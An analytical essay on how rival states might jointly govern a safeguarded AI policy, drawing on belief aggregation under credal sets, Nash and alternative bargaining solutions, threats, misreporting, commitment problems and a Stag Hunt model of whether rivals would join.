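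Even agreement on probabilities can be misleading, as *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out. People may give an event the same probability only because each has different private information, a problem known as complementary ignorance. For example, A's satellites and B's spies might each have found half of the evidence that a third country is preparing a cyberattack. Each half alone might justify a probability of 50%, while both together might justify 90%. Rival governments would be especially prone to this problem, since they have a lot of secret information and good reasons not to share it.

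The 2013 paper by Gilboa and colleagues has a test that might be more practical for rivals. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it and there is a single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it. In one of the paper's examples, Ann thinks oil will probably cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks it probably won't, and each stakes a dollar. Both expect to profit, but no single probability gives both an expected gain, so the bet fails the test. In another, a cautious founder who is 90% sure her start-up will succeed sells half of the profit to an investor who puts the chance at 30%. The deal passes because the investor is more willing to bear the risk, so both would want it under a range of shared beliefs.

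This test does not require knowing what anyone really believes, which is a considerable advantage when governments conceal their beliefs, although they may conceal their utilities too. The test would fit naturally into the stakeholders' final review in Dalrymple's plan.

### What the theory permits when beliefs are ranges

The classic impossibility results assume that each party has one precise probability distribution. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) extends the analysis to sets of distributions like those in the OAA. In the paper's example, France puts the probability that a climate policy leads to 4°C of warming at 10–50%, and Britain puts it at 40–60%. A party "unambiguously" prefers one policy to another if the first does at least as well as the second under every distribution in the party's set.

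If the European Union must respect every unanimous preference of this kind, it may use only the distributions that both governments find plausible, so its range has to lie within 40–50%. Suppose a choice affects only France, which is certain it would benefit, and Britain doesn't care. If the EU used a distribution that France had ruled out, it might refuse something that France wants and nobody opposes. The same argument excludes distributions that Britain has ruled out. If no distribution is plausible to both governments, the EU can satisfy the rule only by giving one country no weight.

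The overlap would be a strange basis for a safety limit. In the grid example, A's range for policy P is 0.5–1% and B's is 1–4%. If harm is the only thing in doubt, the ranges overlap only at 1%, and P passes. B would have to ignore its fear that the figure is higher merely because A doesn't share it.

Danan and colleagues also study a weaker rule, under which the group must respect unanimity only when all parties have the same tastes about the possible outcomes. The group's beliefs may then lie anywhere in the convex hull, which is 10–60% in the climate example. The hull is therefore easiest to justify for outcomes that both sides want to avoid, such as hospital blackouts or pandemics. It is a poor rule for one country's private affairs, where a pessimistic neighbour could veto harmless choices.

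The weaker rule sets only an upper bound, so the group could stay inside the hull and still ignore one side. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) adds a lower bound by requiring that if no party considers one option at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. This requirement also applies only where tastes agree. As a result, for any distribution that A finds plausible and any that B finds plausible, the group's set must contain some blend of the two.

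Smaller sets than the whole hull also satisfy both bounds. The countries could average their sets with fixed weights. Policy P passes with 70% of the weight on A's beliefs, where its range is 0.65–1.9%, but fails with equal weights, where its range is 0.75–2.5%. Such an average sacrifices less performance than the full hull, but B no longer has a guarantee in its own model, and the two countries also have to agree on the weights.

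Kurata and Nakamura also show that signing one shared model may not solve the problem for rivals. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the probability of a future event between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, while Bob would get −70 if it happens and 30 if it doesn't. Ann expects to gain 10 if the probability is 80%, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20%. So neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, even though their payoffs from the reform always add up to −40. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that must respect all such shared reservations has to ignore someone's goals, except among parties that share a single precise distribution. Sharing a credal set isn't enough for this exception, because each party can pick out the part of the set that suits it.

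Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, finds a different obstacle for a planner who worries that everybody's model is distorted. The planner may use any set of beliefs inside the hull, but ends up selecting one individual's belief, because a single belief gives the highest measured welfare and the planner distrusts blends as statistical artefacts that nobody proposed. A coalition should therefore probably settle which models count before anyone looks for policies. Otherwise, whoever merges the models can improve the result by leaving out the inconvenient ones.

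Blending beliefs becomes possible again in Mudekereza's framework if the parties have different tastes, share at least one belief and have belief sets of a particular geometric shape. The planner then gives more weight to parties with smaller sets, out of respect for their greater confidence. This would reward hostile states for overstating their certainty.

### Weights that follow the predictions

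In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch (2017) asks how one machine should act for two parties with different goals and beliefs, such as two nations, whether "allies or adversaries". As in the OAA, the parties' models need to share only the actions and observations.

The machine can choose between policies at random before it starts, so the pairs of expected values that it can offer the parties form a convex region. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this region and therefore maximises a weighted sum:

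w_A × (value to A in A's model) + w_B × (value to B in B's model)

Critch then treats the weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands on A, the world follows A's model and A's goals are the right ones, and likewise for B. (This is the hidden label from above, with fixed probabilities attached to it.) A machine that acts optimally in this imaginary world learns about the coin from what it observes, by Bayes' rule. After a series of observations, its priorities are therefore:

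weight of A : weight of B = w_A × P_A(observations) : w_B × P_B(observations)

where both probabilities take the machine's own actions as given. Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and A gives some event a probability of 90% while B gives it 10%. If the event happens, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9:1 in A's favour. If it doesn't happen, they become 1:9. After two such successes for A the ratio is 81:1, and after three it is 729:1. B's forecasts were wrong, and as a result the machine almost stops serving B's goals.

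Critch uses a cake to illustrate why both parties would agree to this. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot that divides it, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives all of it to Alice when it looks red and all of it to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from half a cake. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake can give both of them an expected 27.

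In Critch's interpretation, a Pareto-optimal policy settles bets between its owners until no further bet appeals to both. If their beliefs are identical, they have nothing to bet on, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's formula. But the cake policy is also a clear case of spurious unanimity. It yields a total value of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing yields 40. It also fails the no-betting test because no single probability of red makes both better off. Alice gains only if that probability is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third.

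Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply the theorem to treaties and joint ventures. They suggest that making the implicit bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties will still honour the contract after one of them has lost a bet. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, generalise Harsanyi's theorem in the same way. They also built a simple agent of this kind and studied it in a simple environment.

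A confident government might accept such a contract because it expects to win the bets. A hostile state seems much less likely to keep to it after losing. At 9:1, a system that may control vital infrastructure mostly serves the rival, so the loser would do better to leave or sabotage it. A short time limit lowers the stakes but lets the loser refuse renewal sooner.

The weights also depend on all the observations together, so a country that forecasts electricity demand well would gain influence over every other decision, including ones about war and peace, where nobody had tested its judgement. A country could sometimes also gain influence by causing an event it had predicted.

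Critch acknowledges several of the difficulties. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and does not want to revise its own beliefs in response, which is a demanding assumption for governments with intelligence services. He notes that parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Pareto-optimality also doesn't ensure that a deal is acceptable, since a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto-optimal.

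### Whether a worst-case rule avoids the bet

Whether the bets remain depends on how the parties use the hull. If it serves only as a safety limit, they do. If Dalrymple's bargaining solver scores policies for each stakeholder in that stakeholder's own model, then, like Critch's machine, it has an incentive to choose a policy that settles bets, and the limit only restricts how much harm those bets can do. Critch's theorem assumes precise beliefs, so it doesn't carry over exactly to credal sets, but the incentive does. If Alice put the probability of red at 80–95% and Bob put it at 5–20%, the betting policy would be worth at least 24 to each of them, compared with 20 from sharing.

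The parties might not notice such a bet, because it would not be written in the specification. The policy would just behave differently after different observations. Reviewers could look for it by comparing what the policy does for each side after an event that A expected and after one that B expected.

The result changes if both parties score every policy by its worst case over the merged hull. In the cake example, the hull allows any probability of red from 10% to 90%. The betting policy is then worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 to Alice, and the same to Bob, so both prefer to share. More generally, if both sides prefer a policy to some certain outcome under this rule, they prefer it under every belief in the hull, so it passes the no-betting test. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016) provides some theoretical support for a group that scores policies this way, using a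 set of beliefs that contains only weighted averages of its members' beliefs.

The disadvantage is that a fixed worst-case rule doesn't change as evidence shows which side was right. B's 4% estimate would still block policy P after thirty winters in which A's forecasts had been much better. Updating the hidden label's probability by Bayes' rule doesn't help if the prior can be anything from 0 to 1, because a prior probability of 1 that B is right stays at 1 after any evidence that B considered possible.

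The countries could instead agree at the start that each model has at least a 10% chance of being the right one. After one event that A gave 90% and B gave 10%, the probability of A's model would lie between 50% and about 99%. After two, it would be at least 90%. If the two countries' estimates of harm had not changed in the meantime, the worst case for P would then be:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

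P would now pass. B gives up a little protection at the start, because a 2% limit over these blends guarantees only a limit of about 2.2% in B's own model. B gives up more protection as its forecasts fail.

A state might find this easier to accept than Critch's contract. The state would lose influence over the joint risk estimate, but its goals would keep their full weight. Critch's theorem implies that the two sides would forgo some gains that both expected when they signed, but only gains that come from their differing forecasts.

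## Theory: how the bargaining step would work between rivals

Several policies may pass the safety check, and two rival states will seldom rank them the same way. Dalrymple leaves the choice to a bargaining solver, but his 2022 post describes it in one sentence, so the details have to come from bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that John Nash helped found. In the examples below, the two countries that share a grid agree on the facts and differ only in what they want. The numbers are illustrative.

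### From policies to a set of outcomes

The solver starts with a set of policies, each from a training run that maximises a different weighted sum of the two countries' utilities. A run with 90% of the weight on A, for example, produces a policy that mostly serves A. Each policy can be plotted as a point (u_A, u_B), its utility to each country. Large training runs are expensive, and in its 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple's programme requested methods that find the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of iterations.

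Suppose the countries can build the control room on only one side of the border, which leaves two policies, worth (9, 1) and (1, 9). If they toss a fair coin to choose, each expects ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5. Other probabilities give the other points on the straight line between the two policies. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, uses such lotteries to justify treating the set of reachable outcomes as convex. He adds that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. Without lotteries, a symmetrical rule could not choose between (9, 1) and (1, 9).

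This still works if each country scores a policy by its worst case over a credal set. A lottery between two policies then scores at least as high as their average, because the distribution that is worst for one policy may not be worst for the other.

But training on weighted sums can miss a compromise. Suppose a third policy runs two smaller control rooms and is worth (4, 4). With equal weights it scores 4 while the other two score 5, and with unequal weights one of the others is further ahead, so no training run will return it. Both countries would also prefer the coin toss beforehand. But the loser of the toss gets only 1, and would rather leave if it could get 2 without any agreement. Neither country would leave a policy worth 4. If no court can hold the states to a lost toss, the compromise that training misses may be the only policy that lasts.

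The order of the draw and the vote matters for the same reason. In Dalrymple's outline, the draw comes before the stakeholders' vote, so a country that lost the draw could vote no and hope for a better one. To prevent this, both countries would have to approve the lottery and commit to its result before the draw.

The two countries would also need a random source that neither controls, since a country that ran the draw itself could repeat it in private until it got the result it wanted. With a public source such as drand, they can announce in advance which future number they will use and which values select which policy.

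### Two selection rules

With the disagreement point written as d = (d_A, d_B), Nash's rule is:

maximise (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) sets out the four conditions from which Nash derived this product. The result must not depend on the units or the zero point in which either party measures utility. It must be Pareto-optimal. It must be symmetrical if the situation is. Finally, if the parties lose options that they would not have chosen, their choice must stay the same.

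The proof starts by setting the disagreement point at zero and choosing units in which the outcome with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No reachable outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a larger product. The set of reachable outcomes therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge passes through (1, 1). Symmetry and Pareto-optimality select (1, 1) in the larger set. Since that point is also in the original set, the last condition makes it the solution there too.

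In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The two men's units have no common scale, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better. Rival states would probably welcome the lack of a common scale, since nobody has to decide how many blackouts in A are as bad as one flood in B.

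*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces the condition about lost options and still reaches a unique solution. The new condition is that if the options improve so that B can get more at every level of A's utility, B must not end up with less. The resulting rule first finds the most that each party could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. It then gives each party the same fraction of its maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

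The two rules can give quite different results. In the table, the utilities add up to at most 10 and disagreement gives (0, 0).

| Further limits | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| B can get at most 4 | (6, 4) | (7.1, 2.9) |
| B at most 4, A at most 7 | (6, 4) | (6.4, 3.6) |

B's limit could come from a small grid that can use only so much extra power. Under Nash's rule, B gets 4, the closest it can come to 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each side's share is proportional to its maximum, which is 10 for A and 4 for B. A therefore gets 2.5 times as much as B, and B gets 10 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2.9.

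The last row shows the results without the policies that are best for A. Nobody was going to choose those policies, and removing them doesn't change Nash's result, but it gives B almost 0.8 more under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Under that rule, a country could gain by keeping its rival's favorite outcomes off the list or by adding its own. Under Nash's rule, removing options helps only if it removes the outcome that the rule would have selected. Control of Dalrymple's agenda-setting system would therefore be worth more under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

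A government that can guess the shape of the set will argue for the rule that favors it. The countries would be more likely to agree on a rule before training, when neither can predict the policies well.

### What disagreement is worth

In 2023, Dalrymple suggested using the random dictator lottery as the disagreement point. In the example where B can get at most 4, A's favourite outcome is (10, 0). B's favourite gives B 4, but B may not care whether A gets 6 or nothing. If B leaves A the 6, the average of the two favourites is (8, 2), which the solver cannot improve because it is already Pareto-optimal. If B would leave A nothing, the average is (5, 2), and Nash's rule then selects (6.5, 3.5). B therefore gets 1.5 more by being spiteful, or by successfully passing itself off as spiteful. The countries could require a dictator to break ties in the other's favour, but B could avoid a tie by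 reporting a tiny dislike of A's success.

An advantage of the lottery is that it depends only on which of the permitted policies each side likes best, so a country can't improve its position in the solver by moving troops or cutting cables. But the lottery is only a baseline for the calculation. If the vote fails, the outcome depends on what the two countries do to each other. A country that can make that outcome worse for its rival can still put pressure on the vote or on the choice of baseline.

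### Threats

Suppose the countries use the real consequences of failure as the disagreement point. Their utilities can add up to 10, with no other limit, and without a deal each gets 2. Agreement creates a surplus of 10 − 4 = 6, which Nash's rule divides equally, so the result is (5, 5). In general, when the utilities add up to 10:

u_A = (10 + d_A − d_B) / 2

Now A commits to cutting a cable if the talks fail. Cutting it would lower A's payoff by 1 and B's by 2, so the disagreement point moves to (1, 0) and the result becomes (5.5, 4.5). Carrying out the threat would hurt both countries, but making it benefits A because the split depends only on the difference between d_A and d_B.

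B can make the same kind of threat. If both do, a failure might leave them at (−1, −1). The difference is zero again, so the result returns to (5, 5). Neither has gained anything, but each would now lose 6 instead of 3 if bargaining broke down. Neither would want to drop its threat alone, since the other would then get 5.5.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cases where players can threaten each other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise the procedure. Each player first chooses a threat without knowing the other's, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The players then receive the Nash solution for that point. In the first stage, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the choice of threats is a strictly competitive game. Nash proved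 that this game has an equilibrium with a unique payoff for each player.

The theory assumes that the players can't take back their threats. In Kuhn and colleagues, Harsanyi defines a cooperative game as one in which players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Two hostile states may be unable to make either. If the talks failed, A would have to give up 1 to cut the cable, and B may doubt that A would do it. A government could make its threat more believable by having an automatic system carry it out, but this would also make an accident more likely.

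Abreu and Pearce show that threats can matter even without this assumption if the parties affect each other while they negotiate, as countries do before a treaty on trade or pollution. In the model, each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. A rational player can secure almost all of its share under Nash's theory by imitating a type that insists on that share and meanwhile carries out the threat the theory recommends. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), they find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such a long relationship than in Nash's static game.

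Both papers assume that the players can sign enforceable contracts. According to the 2007 paper, many divisions of the surplus can persist without such contracts, and the theory doesn't predict which one will. Its predictions are therefore least reliable for states that don't trust each other to keep an agreement.

With more than two parties, groups can also make threats. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) proposes maximizing the product of the parties' gains over their individual disagreement points, subject to the constraint that every group gets at least what it could achieve by itself. Suppose countries A, B and C can share 12 and each gets nothing alone. Maximizing the product gives each of them 4. If A and B could obtain 10 without C and divide it as they liked, they would have to receive at least 10 together, so A and B would get 5 each and C would get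 2. Adding neutral countries to a consortium could therefore protect a weak state or isolate it, depending on which countries they could form a group with.

### Rules that reward threats less

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post, Diffractor objects that rules like Nash's 1953 rule encourage everyone to invent new ways of hurting others. Suppose the parties can pay each other, and one has a weapon that it is indifferent to using but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The weapon is then worth $500 to its owner in the negotiation. Diffractor suggests a disagreement point at which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other does. A would then leave the cable alone, because cutting it would lower A's own payoff by 1, and the result would stay at (5, 5).

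Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", in the same series of posts. The differences are easiest to see when only one country has a decision to make and the countries can pay each other. Suppose B controls a power line:

| B's action | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Run the line for both countries | 8 | 2 |
| Run it for B alone | 1 | 4 |
| Shut it | −5 | 3 |

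All the rules lead B to run the line for both countries, for a total of 10, but they give different payments. Under Nash's threat theory, B threatens to shut the line, and the result is (1, 9). If B's fallback is the action it likes best, the countries start from (1, 4) and split the surplus of 5, which gives (3.5, 6.5). Under the ROSE value, A pays B just enough to match what B could get from its favorite action, so the result is (6, 4).

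The outcome under the fallback rule can also change abruptly when a party's preferences change. If shutting the line were worth 4.01 to B rather than 3, it would become B's favourite action, and A's share would fall from 3.5 to about 0.5. Under the ROSE value, A's share would fall only from 6 to 5.99. With the fallback rule, B would therefore gain a lot by coming to value shutting the line slightly more. A commenter on Diffractor's post pointed out that the rule gives parties this incentive to change their preferences before they bargain.

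When both countries have decisions to make, the ROSE value averages two cases, one in which A moves first and one in which B does. The first mover chooses an action and works out how much surplus it could keep after giving the other side enough to cooperate. Suppose A acquires a weapon that lowers B's utility by 5 whatever B does. Using it would reduce both their combined utility and the amount A must give B by 5, so A would gain nothing and the weapon has no effect on the bargain.

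A conditional threat, such as "we will cut the cable unless you choose our policy", still works under the ROSE value, but its payoff is proportional to what the threatener stands to gain, not to the damage it would do. The rule can also be hard on a party that has already spent its money. If B built the line for A's benefit and has no other use for it, A owes B almost nothing once the line exists, so B would need a contract before building.

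For a pure bargaining problem, such as dividing 10, the ROSE solution lies halfway between the two sides' favourite outcomes, counting only outcomes that neither side would walk away from. With the disagreement point at (2, 2), the favourites are (8, 2) and (2, 8), and the result is (5, 5). After A's threat moves the disagreement point to (1, 0), the favourites are (10, 0) and (1, 9), and the result is (5.5, 4.5), the same as under Nash's rule.

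But suppose the specification already excludes every policy that gives either country less than 2. After the threat, the favourites are still (8, 2) and (2, 8) and the result is still (5, 5), whereas under Nash's rule the result still moves to (5.5, 4.5). For safety reasons, Dalrymple wants the specification to guarantee everyone some minimum. With a suitable bargaining rule, the same minimum would also make threats less profitable. The two countries would have to agree on it before either made a threat, which may be the harder part.

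Another approach is to let threats affect the split but make failure less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, has a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that make everyone better off whatever the original strategies were. In the cable example, the countries could replace the planned sabotage with a milder penalty that changes the disagreement payoffs from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The difference is still 1, so A still gets 5.5, but each country is better off by 1 if talks break down. The countries can do this without agreeing on what is fair. The agenda warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule out such an improvement, so the parties would have to arrange it early.

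### Misreported preferences

Nash assumes that the bargainers fully know each other's preferences. In Dalrymple's plan, the solver has only the information that the stakeholders and their elicitors put into the specifications, and a government can often gain by misrepresenting its preferences.

Under Nash's rule, a country can't change the outcome by multiplying all its reported utilities by ten, but it can gain by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal. If B's true fallback is 2 and it reports 4, its share rises from 5 to 6. But if both countries report 6, their fallbacks add up to 12, and the solver will wrongly find that no agreement can help them both.

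A party can also lie about its attitude to risk. Suppose A and B divide €10 million, A values money in proportion to the amount, and B's utility is the square root of the amount. B is therefore more cautious about gambles. Nash's rule gives A two-thirds and B one-third:

maximise x × √(10 − x), so x ≈ 6.7

If B reports the same attitude as A, it gets €5 million instead of €3.3 million. *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian, 1979) shows that when two people divide a single good, each does best to report a utility that rises in a straight line with their share, whatever the other reports. Both do so, and they split the good equally regardless of their real preferences.

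When there are several issues, lying can also waste value. Suppose the countries must settle a reservoir level and the route of a new cable. Winning the reservoir question is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, and winning the cable question is worth 4 to A and 6 to B. If both are honest, each wins the question it cares about more, and the result is worth 6 to each. But if B knows A's values and reports 5.9 for the reservoir and 4.1 for the cable, the solver treats B as giving up its main interest and compensates it with a 15% chance of winning the reservoir question in addition to the cable. B's true utility rises to about 6.6, while A's falls to about 5.1, so A loses more than B gains.

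Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that better rules can't remove the problem entirely. In their setting, the buyer and seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and the two ranges of possible values overlap. No procedure can then guarantee every worthwhile trade while also giving both sides a reason to be honest, letting either side refuse to take part, and running without outside money. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure makes a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, and it captures about 84% of the available gains.

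An AI elicitor could still reduce honest mistakes, since governments don't always know what they want, by asking about thousands of specific trajectories. It could point out where a ministry's answers contradict each other or don't fit its budget and past decisions, which would make careless lies easier to detect. But a government that answers every question as though it were less cautious than it is will look consistent, and an elicitor it controls might help it do this.

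The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any bargaining procedure, so an elicitor can get around it only by changing the conditions it assumes. For instance, it could turn private information into shared information by reading B's reservoir gauges and fuel stocks directly and estimating B's fallback from them. B would be letting a machine that its rival also trusts examine its weak points, and A would learn from the same data where a threat would hurt most. A hostile state might accept this for reservoirs but would probably refuse it for air defences.

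The random dictator lottery avoids the problem more simply. Each party names only its favourite policy and has no reason to lie, because its answer matters only if it wins. The incentive to lie returns when the solver uses the lottery as a starting point and each party has to report how much it would gain from something better. The countries could stop at the lottery and accept the waste, but the loser would have to live with its rival's favourite policy.

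### Agreements that shift power

Even with honest reports and no threats, a state may reject a good agreement because it expects the other side to demand a new one later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that rational states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to the losses and risks of war. He finds essentially two reasons they might still fight. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

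Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, this year and for ten more years. A war now would decide who gets it for all eleven years. Each state has a 50% chance of winning and would lose 1 from the fighting itself, so each expects 0.5 × 11 − 1 = 4.5. An equal split for eleven years would give each 5.5.

Next year, however, A will be strong enough to have an 80% chance of winning. B would then expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a war, so A could force B to accept about that much for the remaining ten years. Even if A gives B everything this year, B expects only 1 + 1 = 2 from peace. B is therefore better off fighting now, although both would prefer a reliable equal split. A may sincerely promise to keep that split, but next year it will have both the power and a reason to change the split.

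The pivotal process in Dalrymple's plan could easily cause such a shift. A system that defends both countries against rogue AI may use data centres, sensors or factories that are mostly in A. Fearon also applies his argument to bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory, and this infrastructure would be similar. A Pareto-optimal policy could make B better off in every year it runs and still leave B at A's mercy afterwards.

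The countries could add a desideratum that keeps their relative power within agreed limits. This would rule out some otherwise attractive policies, and the countries would need a way to describe military power in the world model.

The policy might also serve as a commitment. If it controls the grid and neither government can change it, A can't go back on the agreed division of electricity while the policy runs, a guarantee that treaties rarely offer. Because the policy has a timer but no off switch, neither country can threaten to shut it down early as a bargaining tactic. But the certificate covers only what the policy does, and A's soldiers could still seize the building where it runs. The commitment therefore depends on B's ability to prevent or deter a seizure.

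### When the policy expires

Dalrymple would set the top-level policy's time limit by weighing the harm from lock-in against the time researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of AI alignment. A limit also appeals to rivals because a bad bargain eventually ends. A country that is unsure about the model, the rule or its own preferences risks less by signing a five-year agreement than a fifty-year one.

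The countries also bargain again at the end date, when the disagreement point may have moved. Say they started from (2, 2) and agreed on (5, 5). While the policy ran, A built large batteries, and B closed its old gas plants because the shared grid worked so well. If the policy now stopped without a successor, A would get 4 and B only 1. Nash's rule then gives (6.5, 3.5), so honouring the agreement has left B with 1.5 less than it got under the first bargain.

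If B foresees this, it will keep its gas plants. By the formula above, each extra unit of fallback raises a country's share by half a unit, so a country can justify paying up to half a unit for it, even if it never expects to use the backup. Both countries may therefore waste money on independence from a system they both want. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen say that ordinary bargaining theory handles contract renewals badly because it ignores the strategic choices behind each side's disagreement payoff. Abreu and Pearce note that models in which the parties affect each other during the talks can have many equilibria, some with long delays, even when both sides have the same information.

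A shorter term leaves less time for power to shift before the next negotiation, but gives the stronger side more chances to use its advantage. Shorter terms can help when the countries can't divide a choice. Instead of tossing a coin once between policies worth (9, 1) and (1, 9), they can alternate between them every year. Each country still averages 5, and the one currently worse off has a reason to stay because its turn comes next. A coin toss could decide who goes first. Alternation becomes fragile near the end of the agreement, when one country has no more good years to wait for.

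The bargaining depends heavily on what happens if the countries reach the end date without a new agreement. If the old policy continues, each country gets 5 and neither can use expiry as a threat, but a country that likes the old policy can block a change forever. If everything shuts down, neither country can lock in the old policy, but B's share falls to 3.5.

They could agree in advance on a caretaker policy between these extremes. It would keep the hospitals supplied and maintain the safety limits but suspend the more profitable exchanges, so that each country received, say, 3. A renewal from (3, 3) leads back to (5, 5). This works only if neither country can get more than 3 by leaving, and A could do so with its batteries. The caretaker policy would also need its own end date, because otherwise a side content with 3 could keep it running indefinitely.

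## The programme's two-player model of whether rivals would join

Bargaining over policies can begin only if both states agree to hold back their most powerful AI until they have proofs of its safety. Either could refuse and try to win the race. Dalrymple analyses this choice with a small game in Appendix B of his 2024 thesis for ARIA. He hoped a successful programme would change expectations enough to create a "new, cooperative Nash equilibrium", a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

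### The choice and the three games

Two players each choose "safe design" or "mainstream" once, without seeing the other's choice. A player that chooses safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period is over, which may take many years. A mainstream player accepts no such limit.

What they should do depends on how they rank the four outcomes:

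| Game | Each player's ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Deadlock | Mainstream alone, both mainstream, both safe, safe alone |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mainstream alone, both safe, both mainstream, safe alone |
| Stag Hunt | Both safe, mainstream alone, both mainstream, safe alone |

In a Deadlock, the players don't want an agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma they do, but each gains by breaking it, so they need penalties or something else that changes the payoffs. The Stag Hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each player does best by choosing whatever it expects the other to choose, so the game has two equilibria, and an agreement can hold without penalties if each side is confident enough that the other will keep it.

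The same technology can produce different games at different decisions, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a country that has the only one can take 2 from its rival. A country then gets 1 if only it builds, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build, and −2 if only its rival builds, so the decision to build is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under a few assumptions, the later decision about whether to use the weapons is a Stag Hunt.

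### Assumptions and payoffs

Dalrymple gives an accident a utility of 0 for both players, whoever causes it. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well has a utility of 1. His other assumptions are:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Accident risk if the winner uses mainstream AI | 50% |
| Accident risk if the winner uses safe design | 0.6% |
| Each player's chance of winning if both choose the same | 50% |
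| Chance that a lone safe player beats a mainstream rival | 5% |
| What the loser gets if a mainstream player wins | 10% of the winner's utility |
| What the loser gets if safe design wins | At least 99% of the winner's utility |
| Annual discount rate | 5.33% |

Safe design is also less profitable at first. It earns only a fraction α₀ of mainstream AI's value for T years, and the full value after that. Over the whole future, it therefore keeps this share of mainstream value:

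α = 1 − (1 − α₀)(1 − 1.0533^−T)

For the outcome he hoped the programme would make possible, Dalrymple uses 16.9% for 10 years:

α = 1 − (1 − 0.169)(1 − 1.0533^−10) ≈ 0.663

Only about 7 of these 66 percentage points come from the first decade. The rest depends on the coalition ending the acute risk period on time and then lifting the restrictions. At 16.9%, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if the restricted period lasts longer than about 17 years.

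The four expected payoffs follow from these numbers:

both safe: 0.994 × 0.663 × (1 + 0.99)/2 ≈ 0.66

both mainstream: 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2 ≈ 0.28

mainstream alone: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 ≈ 0.51

safe alone: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

The game is a Stag Hunt. A player that expects its rival to choose safe design gets 0.66 by doing the same and 0.51 by choosing mainstream AI. If it expects the rival to choose mainstream AI, it gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing safe design.

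The thesis gives three different values for α₀: 16.9% in the main calculation, 16.6% in the caption of another chart, and 20% in Dalrymple's text description of the main chart. The resulting values of α are 66.3%, 66.2% and 67.6%, so the game is the same in every case.

A slightly more important discrepancy is in Dalrymple's statement that the cooperative equilibrium requires a period shorter than 15 years and more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value. At those limits, α is 48.6%, below the roughly 50.5% required for a Stag Hunt. Reaching that threshold would require either shortening the period to about 14 years or raising the share of value to nearly 9%.

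The chart also shows people's beliefs separately from the actual values. Dalrymple placed beliefs at the time at 30 years and 3%, in the Deadlock region. He hoped the programme would move them to 13 years and 6%, just inside the Stag Hunt region, even if the actual values were better. A working technology would therefore not be enough if a rival government thought it was decades away.

### The loser's share

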